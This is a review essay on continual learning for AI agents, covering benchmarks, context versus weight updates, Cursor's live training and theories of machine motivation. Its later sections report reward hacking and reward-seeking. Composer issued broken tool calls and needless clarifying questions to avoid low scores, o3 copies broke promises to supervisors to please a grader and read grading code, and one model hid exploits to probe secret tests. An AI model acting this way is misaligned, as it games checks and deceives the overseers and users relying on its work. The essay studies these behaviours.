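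In games like these, a trained model no longer needs more practice than a person, and the improvement didn't require weight updates during play. But Astra had already been through an enormous amount of training, so the result doesn't measure how efficiently it learned beforehand. The games are also small, with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize writes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, where a rule that held on Monday may fail on Friday because a colleague changed something.

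### Playing the same game ten times

Carrying lessons from one long attempt to the next is harder than learning within one short game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this harder skill with an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test. An agent plays it ten times and can score up to 21 objectives each time. Only the better of its last two games counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment. The software summarises the conversation whenever it gets too long, and Epoch AI encourages the agent to preserve specific information in notes.

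In July 2026, agents that played ten games, including practice games, did no better than agents that played only the two scored ones, and some did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best players.

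Part of Astra's initial jump came from a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Finding a shortcut that earlier models had missed is also a kind of learning, but Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning in general.

Agents still had trouble managing their notes. An outside audit in July found that they left contradictions uncorrected and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it is testing. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that did make its agents reorganise their notes might get better results. Epoch AI also let agents play 18 games and found that the extra practice had little effect, whereas a person still improving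 after ten games would usually expect to benefit from the next eight.

### Assignments that build on each other

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the later ones draw on the earlier ones. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It has to list the bug fixes in the newer version, investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, show that the result is secure, and write a notice for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes throughout the exam.

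The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.67% of the 600 assignments when allowed a second try after feedback. This figure understates its performance, because failing one assignment ends the task and all the later ones count as failures. It passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or about 76%. In 28 tasks, it completed all five assignments.

Its pass rate was 86% on first assignments, and then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% on the next four among the tasks still running. The rate didn't fall steadily even though later assignments have longer checklists. This may not be a sign of learning, because the tasks still running by the fifth assignment are probably the ones that suited the system from the start. The CLE Team point out that a second run, with the notes erased before each task, would show how much the retained knowledge helped, but they report no such run. The exam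 is therefore good evidence of how well agents handle connected work, but weak evidence of whether they learn from it.

The 5.3-point median improvement from feedback and a second try has the same problem. Part of it may reflect lessons that carried over to later work, but a model can fix a rejected report without getting better at writing later ones.

The exam does show that the software around a model matters. The CLE Team ran the same six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When allowed a second try, the models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The two programs differ in more than memory, so better notes may not account for the whole gap.

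### Past attempts against new weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the fairest comparison between context and weight updates. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four environments. The model made 16 attempts at each new task before learning anything from it, and only those attempts counted, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. All versions of the agent learned only from their own attempts and the feedback on them.

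One version replayed past attempts in the model's context, another updated a small set of extra weights by reinforcement learning (GRPO), and a third did both. The table shows the success rates for the replay rule with the highest average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space was full.

| Environment | No learning | Past attempts in context | Weight updates | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
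| Fixing bugs in one codebase | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Weight updates alone did better only on database queries, and the margin was small. That environment had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the others, so there was more experience to train on. Longer series of tasks might therefore favour weight updates, but one environment is weak evidence for that.

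Combining context with weight updates gave the best average, but it beat context alone by only 2.2 points, and performance on file management got worse. Weight updates helped more consistently when the context also contained failed attempts, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving results in all 20 task series. The training method also mattered. Self-distillation from feedback, used alone, lowered the average to 27.1%.

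The agents' behaviour suggests why the two kinds of learning can work better together. With past attempts in context, agents stopped looking up things they already knew, such as how an app's commands worked. But they also started to skip checks that every new task needs. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, or $29.75 each. One agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted its work without checking it. An agent that had also updated its weights calculated the right amount, read back its payment requests and then submitted. The context-only agent succeeded in ten of 16 attempts at this task, while the agent that used both succeeded in all 16.

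Similar patterns appeared in the other environments. Past attempts seem to give the model facts about the workplace and a habit of hurrying, which reinforcement learning corrects because hurried attempts fail more often. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the extra checks caused the extra successes. If the explanation is right, it fits Javed's example of learning to walk again, where the problem was an old skill and not a missing fact. A larger model might need only a note saying "check the amounts before you submit", but Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test that.

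### When the lessons overwrite each other

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues report results less favourable to fixed weights in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, another small model, and found that the best method depended on how the world was changing.

The model was first trained on three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, financial calculations and biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. The most reliable method was a form of self-distillation that updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version. It was the only method whose scores ended at or above their starting level in all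 three subjects.

The pattern was different when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the correct one. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without this kind of drop on unchanged facts.

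GRPO did badly in a test with noisy feedback, in which the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Even a sound prediction is often wrong by chance, so training sometimes rewarded bad reasoning. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years from about 50% to about 62%, while GRPO and the methods that rewrite instructions lowered it.

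Harrington and colleagues conclude that methods based on prompts are not enough in most situations. Their results show that a system can forget even when its weights never change, because editing one shared set of instructions for biology can delete what helped with finance. But a developer could keep separate notes for each subject and retrieve the relevant ones, as Spark does. The study also didn't test simply keeping past attempts in context, which worked best for Mirtaheri and colleagues. So its results are stronger evidence against putting everything in one set of instructions than against fixed weights in general.

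### When the skill is missing

Notes are only useful to a model that can act on them. The most direct evidence comes from Tablan and colleagues, who gave Mistral Large the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. On 49 banking tasks that Mistral had never solved alone but Sonnet had solved at least once, the rules raised Mistral's success rate from zero to about 31%. Mistral still failed most of its attempts, even though the same store of rules had been enough for Sonnet to solve each task. Some failures may have come from poor searches of the store, and others from an inability to follow a rule through a long conversation.

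A model that never succeeds at a task also has little worth writing down. Harrington and colleagues asked agents to carry out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, failed every chain with more than one step. After training on recordings of a stronger agent's successes, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones. A larger model, with 32 billion weights, already completed 32.4% of the three-step chains, and a playbook built from past attempts raised that to 46.5%. The researchers didn't try a playbook on the smaller model, so we don't know whether one would have helped, but that model had no multi-step successes of its own to put in it.

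How well a model learns from context depends on its weights. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, at 2.82% on the unfamiliar games where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The list doesn't give the memory settings behind each score, which may explain some of the difference. Still, both models keep their weights fixed during a game, and Haiku barely learns. A better notebook is unlikely to close that gap for a company using Haiku, but switching to a stronger model probably would.

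## What happens when a deployed model is trained on its own use?

Training a model on how people use it has so far improved it only slightly, and at least one such model has learned to score well without being useful. The most detailed public account comes from Cursor, which retrains two models on users' reactions and releases new versions within hours. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and the other is Composer, a coding agent.

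### Learning when to show nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess what the person will do next, so a good model has to know when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a similar tool, handled this with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place, so they trained the model itself with a policy gradient method:

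∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action, π(a | s) is the probability Tab gave that action, and R is the reward. The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise the average reward J. Training makes each action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the reward. With the simplified rewards from the earlier example (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one), one acceptance counts as much as three rejections, so the effects cancel out when users accept one suggestion in four.

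Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject only 49 instead of 70. Having fewer unwanted suggestions makes it easier to concentrate, but the nearly unchanged number of accepted ones suggests that Tab mostly learned which suggestions to withhold rather than how to write better ones.

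### Training an agent on its users' reactions

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of some software and a program checks the result. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is not. Training on real use avoids that problem and also prevents the model from treating training differently from real work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

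Cursor tested the live training on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained version and others the original. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

- The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.
- Responses came 10.3% faster.

These gains are modest, and the post gives no starting rates or margins of error. If one request in ten had previously led to an annoyed reply, a 3.13% reduction would mean one fewer annoyed reply in about 320 requests. Nobody would notice that in a day's work. Small gains could add up for a company that releases several versions a day if they kept coming, but the post doesn't establish that they do.

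Most of Composer's ability comes from its base model and the training done before the live loop. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training on top of that, continued pretraining and then large-scale reinforcement learning. The live loop starts after both phases.

A model has to be good before live training can improve it, Cassano explains, because people stop using a bad model and then give no feedback. He also calls live training "pretty inefficient" at present. To keep the data on-policy, the company has to wait for users' reactions to the newest version, and expensive chips sit idle in the meantime. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which shows whether a success was typical or lucky, but a real user asks only once and gets annoyed if the answer is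 a wild experiment. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the computing infrastructure, compares live training to "the cherry on top", though Cassano hopes it will one day contribute much more.

The length of the cycle may become a problem too. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most sessions are short. Once agents work alone for many hours, users will react less often. Jackson and colleagues expect those reactions to be clearer, though, because the user will be judging a finished job. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen again as tasks get longer.

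### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer found two ways to avoid low scores without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those examples. Composer therefore learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task.

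A model can learn a behaviour from examples that never reach the training software, probably because the probabilities of its possible actions have to add up to one. Suppose that on some difficult kind of task, Composer makes a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid calls a little less likely. Because the broken calls are left out of the data, training doesn't make them less likely, so their share grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as failures.

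The second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Composer learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

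This is almost the same incentive that Cursor deliberately built into Tab. Showing nothing when in doubt is good behaviour in a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but an agent asked to fix a bug is supposed to fix it.

Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. The risk is bigger because every part of the product, from data collection to scoring, gives the model something to exploit. But while a model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, one that cheats people who are trying to get work done will draw complaints. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each hack helps developers find a flaw in the training setup.

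That argument depends mostly on the "if". In both of Cursor's cases, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and engineers had to find and fix the flaw. These flaws were relatively easy to find, since a broken command or a missing edit leaves an obvious trace. Users are less likely to complain about code that works today but becomes impossible to maintain next year, because they haven't noticed the problem yet. The hacks also show how much engineering a seemingly automatic loop still needs. Under Javed's test for synthetic data, in which all the engineers go on holiday, someone would still have to monitor the reward.

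### One user or a hundred thousand

Javed, who wants a model to learn from one person's stream of data rather than from pooled data, told Sequoia that Cursor's loop is "a very inefficient way of doing it". One of the two problems behind his objection is that users want different things. If 60% of programmers like comments in their code and 40% don't, a shared update moves the model towards comments, however often the minority corrects it. A large model can partly get around this by learning a rule such as "match the style already in the file", which serves both groups with one set of weights. Such a rule doesn't help if the context doesn't show what the user wants, or if the preference is unique to one company.

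The other problem is noise. Suppose users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so that by the 25% standard Tab should hide it. Its average reward is −0.05, but each individual reward is either 0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For the average to stand out from zero by two standard errors, the number of suggestions n has to satisfy

2 × 0.4/√n = 0.05

which gives n = 256. One programmer might take months to see 256 suggestions of the same kind, while Cursor's users as a group might see them within seconds.

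A rough estimate suggests that a shared loop has far more data than one programmer could supply. If a busy programmer triggers 5,000 Tab requests a day and works 230 days a year, a single Tab update uses as much data as that programmer would supply in 22 to 29 years. Each Composer cycle takes five hours and uses "billions" of tokens, assumed here to be 2 billion. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives an average of about 90,000 tokens per task for that model on the company's own benchmark. At that rate, 2 billion tokens is about 22,000 tasks, or nearly ten years of work for a programmer who hands an agent ten tasks a day. Everyday requests are probably shorter than benchmark tasks, so one person would probably need even longer. These figures could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction, but even then nobody could run Cursor's method on their own data alone.

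An individual's model may still be able to learn. Cursor needs a great deal of evidence because it is trying to make an already strong model slightly better for everybody. One person mostly needs the model to get much better at a few things, and the feedback can contain more than an acceptance or a rejection. Two research systems from 2026 rely on this richer feedback.

### Lessons first, then weights

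In the first system, a model writes down what it has learned and training then moves those lessons into the weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, describe a loop for cases where the company can't enter the user's environment and nobody supplies a score:

1. The model works in the user's environment, and the system saves a record of what it did and what happened.
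2. The company's copy of the model reads a few dozen records, one after another, and adds new lessons to a list after each. It does this ten times over, which produces ten different lists.
3. The system takes a second set of records and stops each at every point where the model had to act. The model answers again from there, without any lessons.
4. A frozen copy of the model, which has one of the lists in its context, gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy.
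5. The updated model goes back to the user, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step closely resembles the self-distillation of Hübotter and colleagues, except that the teacher's advantage here comes from general lessons drawn from other attempts rather than from feedback on the same attempt.

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this on two small text games without giving the model the rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares while avoiding two holes, and the model isn't told that H marks a hole. Suppose the model is next to an H and gives a 40% probability to stepping onto it, while the copy that has read "H ends the game" gives 5%. Training then lowers the 40% towards 5%, and with enough training the model avoids holes without being given a list. The table shows the share of games the models won.

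| | Frozen Lake (1.7 billion weights) | Sokoban (4 billion weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No experience | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Lessons in context | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Lessons trained into the weights | 31.1% | 21.4% |

The trained models did better than the same models with the lessons in their prompts. Dong and colleagues explain this by saying that training applies the lessons to many situations that the lists never drew on. More rounds of training improved the models further, and by the third the Frozen Lake model was writing about 30% less text per move. Its ability to follow general instructions barely changed, whereas a version trained to copy the better-informed model's answers lost some of that ability. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that models forget less when they train on their own attempts.

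Training on raw records instead of written lessons raised the Sokoban win rate only from 7.5% to 7.8%. The small Frozen Lake model learned more from its own lessons than from those of a larger model, which raised its win rate to only 22.7%. Dong and colleagues suspect that the larger model's lessons included strategies the small one couldn't carry out.

The final scores are still low. A model that loses two out of three games on a nine-square board after training on at least 1,280 games learns slowly by human standards. The models were small, though, and the experiment had no real users. It is better evidence that text feedback can replace a reward than that this approach works for something like office software.

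### Situations that come only once

The second system, *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what Javed wants. *CLaaS* starts from the fact that a deployed agent usually can't try the same situation twice. A customer who gets a bad answer won't start over so the agent can try fifteen others. That rules out GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task.

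CLaaS runs on two chips, one serving the model while the other trains it. A buffer holds up to 512 of the agent's steps and their outcomes. Once it contains 32 steps, the trainer starts drawing random batches from it to update a small set of extra weights, and the serving chip loads each new version as soon as it is ready. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60, so users wouldn't have to wait for training.

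The learner in this test was a model with 8 billion weights. It had to keep to several rules set by its operator while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model changed its approach after each failure. A program checked every answer and reported the verdict. The learner went through 100 scenarios in order, in five groups of 20.

The model followed the rules 27.2% of the time without any learning. Adding feedback from earlier scenarios to its context did not help (24.1%), but updating its weights by self-distillation raised the rate to 75.2%.

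That last figure comes from testing the final model on all 100 scenarios after it had trained on them. A better guide is each saved version's score on groups of scenarios it had not yet trained on. Those scores averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for context alone, and the versions had trained on an average of only 40 scenarios. This is fast. An assistant that handled ten cases a day would get through 40 in four days, while Composer's loop needs thousands of tasks for each update.

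Much of the speed came from reusing each record many times. Self-distillation ended at 45.3% when the system discarded each record after one update, and reached the 75.2% when it kept records for up to 50 updates. But records become less on-policy as they age. REINFORCE++, which learns only from the pass or fail, improved from 31.2% to 43.9% as the limit rose from one update to 25, but collapsed at 50.

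That collapse is a reason for caution about using the system with real customers. Fallah and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on this limit and on the size of each weight change. When the changes were too large, the model's behaviour broke down within the first 20 to 40 scenarios. The researchers chose the values by trying several and keeping those that worked best on the same task. A deployed assistant that meets each situation once can't repeat its first month under eight different settings, and a bad choice would ruin its only run. It would also need a replacement for the checking program, since few customers judge every reply instantly and reliably.

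The system's results also don't show that a model can learn from one person for years, because they cover only a hundred scenarios of a single kind and one skill, keeping to rules under pressure. Still, of the systems described here, it provides the strongest evidence that weight updates don't require data from many users.

### Longer jobs

Both research systems used short exchanges, while coding agents may make a hundred tool calls in one job. Ronak Malde founded the company Trajectory to train agents on their own use, and his team also uses self-distillation. In AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), he reports that when the team trained models with about 120 billion weights on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls, training became unstable and the models began to make errors in their tool calls.

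One cause is that the model's output can diverge far from what its better-informed copy would produce. The copy's corrections then favor changing course at every step, which makes words like "wait", "but" and "maybe" more likely, until the model has learned mainly to hesitate. Trajectory's remedy is to give less weight to the steps where the two disagree strongly.

Another cause is that the copy's hint can give away too much. If the hint is that a user can't log in because an access token has expired, the model may learn to report expired tokens without investigating. So Trajectory has a language model rewrite the hint as advice to check the logs. Malde says that with these changes, a model with 120 billion weights did better on tasks that often need more than 100 tool calls than one trained by reinforcement learning, but he gives no scores.

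He calls the current state of the art "pseudo-continual" because the data come from real use, but the company still trains the model in batches and then redeploys it. Updating immediately would mean coordinating something like 10,000 sessions at once while the model that produced them keeps changing, and he says a complete solution is still far away.

### The frontier laboratories

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab was publicly known to be updating the weights of its leading model from live use. Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved in 2026.

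SpaceX is the closest to an exception. It acquired Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), so a developer of frontier models now owns the best-documented live loop. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, with records of how developers work with agents. But that training took place before release. The reinforcement learning used difficult problems in environments that engineers specified and large groups of AI agents built. The model was trained on experience from millions of sessions that it hadn't produced itself, and the results of its own choices could be used only to train the next version.

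The later Grok 4.7 had a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, which gave more weight to problems that take many hours to complete. Cursor doesn't mention live updates in describing it. Live training for such a model could hardly keep to Composer's five-hour cycle, because many jobs would still be unfinished when the next version was due.

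## Where would the motivation to learn come from?

People who say that AI systems lack motivation may mean that the systems have no goals, have only goals that somebody else gave them, or don't seek out what they need to learn. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a system can pursue a goal competently without investigating anything beyond it.

Merging learning and acting would give a system better reasons to explore. But it wouldn't determine what the system is rewarded for, which is what most proposals for motivating machines are about.

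### Do language models have goals?

Sutton says language models don't have goals. In his interview with Patel, he used the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and said that anything without goals is just "a behaving system". When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, Sutton replied that it can't be one, because predicting the tokens has no effect on which ones arrive.

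That is a fair point about pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model's commands change files, and its score depends on those files. Sutton made an exception only for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its moves instead of learning them. A goal is harder to reach when a system has to learn the consequences of its actions, but it is still a goal. A coding agent also has to learn some consequences by experiment, such as what an undocumented script does.

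One way to test whether a system has a goal is to change its beliefs about what serves that goal and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this with OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They took saved copies of the model from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They then trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers, because a capable model might recognise a statement about its grader in the prompt as a test. One collection described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other collection reversed these roles. Finally, each model got a coding task that it could finish only by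 breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Share of attempts that broke the promise | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier copy of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later copy of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The team found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, while their preferences among the other parties changed much less.

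So the later model did have something that works like a goal, but in these tests that goal was the grader's approval rather than what its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. In an extreme case they picked out, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward out of habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any notion of a grader. Composer's broken commands may have been such a habit. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

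Reinforcement learning may not turn every model into a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. It was a project for a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

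Reward-seeking can spread without anyone intending it, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every training environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread, based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The report fits one constant to a single training run and compares the resulting predictions with what happened in 318 runs.

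In the simplest equation of this kind, each batch of training raises the log-odds of a behaviour by an amount proportional to its advantage. Suppose a model at first begins 1% of its attempts by working out what the grader rewards, and each batch adds 0.01 to the log-odds of doing so. After 500 batches, it will do this in about 60% of attempts.

Suppose the model uses a trick in 10% of attempts, and the trick is just as valuable but only in one of 50 environments. If each batch comes from a single environment, only ten of the 500 batches will reward the trick, and the model will end up using it in 11% of attempts. If all 500 batches came from that environment, the model would end up using it in 94%. Varied training therefore holds back narrow tricks much more than it does a general strategy.

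*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, also concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The team checked the method on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

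If varied training does favour reward-seeking, that is a problem for proposals to have agents learn from the whole world, since no training could be more varied. Such an agent might have no single grader to study, which could reduce this problem. But Silver and Sutton's design includes a component that produces the reward, and an agent could learn what that component responds to.

Reward-seeking is also only one of the motivations that training might produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Training can only strengthen what a model tries, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this applies to motivations as well as actions: if a model never approaches a task out of something like curiosity, the reward cannot favour that approach.

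### Do agents explore without being told to?

Early language models were bad at exploring. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave models a choice of buttons that each paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. A sensible player tries all the buttons a few times before settling on one. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when its prompt included a running summary of the results, asked it to reason step by step, and hinted that it should balance trying new buttons against using good ones.

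The best models no longer need such hints. They came close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unexplained games, which they couldn't have done without experimenting. They do less well over longer periods, as Epoch AI's board game showed when they improved only slightly from practice games.

Some models also look for information that nobody meant them to find. Højmark and colleagues found that copies of o3 searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of attempts on tests for reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. This takes initiative and is a kind of active learning, since the model designed an action to get information it lacked.

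Current agents therefore do seek out what they need to learn when it helps them win a game or raise a score. These tests don't show whether an agent would investigate anything with no score at stake. A better test would be to leave an agent in an unfamiliar codebase for an hour without a task, then see whether it did later jobs better than a copy that hadn't explored the codebase. In most products, a model never gets that kind of free time because it runs only when someone sends a request.

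### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, and they call such rewards grounded. They object that human raters often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater might like how a cake recipe reads, but someone who has eaten the cake can give better evidence. They count that person's report of how the cake tasted as grounded.

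The world offers millions of things to measure, so something has to choose among them. One proposal is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Suppose the agent gets the user walking much more, and the user complains of exhaustion. The complaint would adjust the network, perhaps to put more weight on sleep, and the agent would then learn to raise the new number. The agent learns to improve the measurements while the user's feedback improves the choice of measurements, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of automatic learning.

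This is a sensible way to turn a vague request into a reward, and it lets users fix a bad reward. But users can correct only what they notice, and they don't notice a slow loss of bone density for years. The agent's motivation also starts with the user's request.

Patel wondered how an agent could stay motivated by a goal as distant as selling a start-up in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, the method behind the signal δ that streaming robots learn from. If signing a first customer raises the agent's estimated chance of success from 10% to 13%, that increase of 0.03 immediately reinforces whatever led to the sale, although no money has arrived. In the same way, a chess program can learn from capturing a piece long before the game ends. This method spreads a distant reward over many small steps, but somebody still has to supply that reward.

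### Could one reward be enough?

Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), proposing that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and outwit squirrels that might steal them. On this view, nobody needs to build in curiosity, because the squirrel would explore a new tree simply because knowing about trees tends to lead to nuts.

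The proposal depends on the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can describe every goal as maximising some reward signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list this hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas. Another is treating learning as finding a solution to a task, when it might be better to think of it as adaptation.

Whether a reward can express even a simple goal depends on what the agent keeps track of. Suppose you want a robot to put your keys in either of two drawers, so long as it always uses the same one. If one drawer earns a larger reward, always using the other counts as a mistake. If both earn the same reward, alternating between them earns as much as sticking to one. No reward that depends only on the current choice expresses what you want. This is easy to fix, since the robot can remember which drawer it used last and the reward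 can depend on that too, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis.

The more practical difficulty is time. A single reward might eventually produce curiosity, but an agent rewarded only for finding nuts has little to learn from until it finds one. This is the main argument for adding a reward for learning itself, which Sutton, despite his faith in reward, told Patel he would include.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

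The simplest version rewards an agent for being surprised. Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), used

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the situation after the agent's action, φ(s′) is the network's own summary of it, φ̂(s′) is the summary the network predicted beforehand, and η sets the size of the reward. The double bars with the square add up the squared differences. An agent with this reward learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without receiving any reward from the game. Dying early sends Mario back to scenery he can already predict, so there is more surprise in staying alive.

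The formula fails if some things never stop being surprising. For example, a room might contain a toy and a screen on which each dot is randomly +1 or −1 at every moment. The best prediction for a dot is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 however long the agent watches. If the toy also starts with an error of 1, and each round of play halves it, an agent that maximises surprise will soon leave the toy and watch the screen forever.

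Learning progress is a better reward here. It compares the average error over some earlier period with the average error now:

r = E_earlier − E_now

| Round | Error on the toy | Progress on the toy | Error on the screen | Progress on the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

The screen gives no reward because the agent never gets better at predicting it. The toy gives less reward with each round, so the agent eventually moves on to something it can still learn. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed this idea for robots in 2007. Babies may do something similar. According to work that Dupoux and colleagues cite, they prefer to look at sequences of medium complexity.

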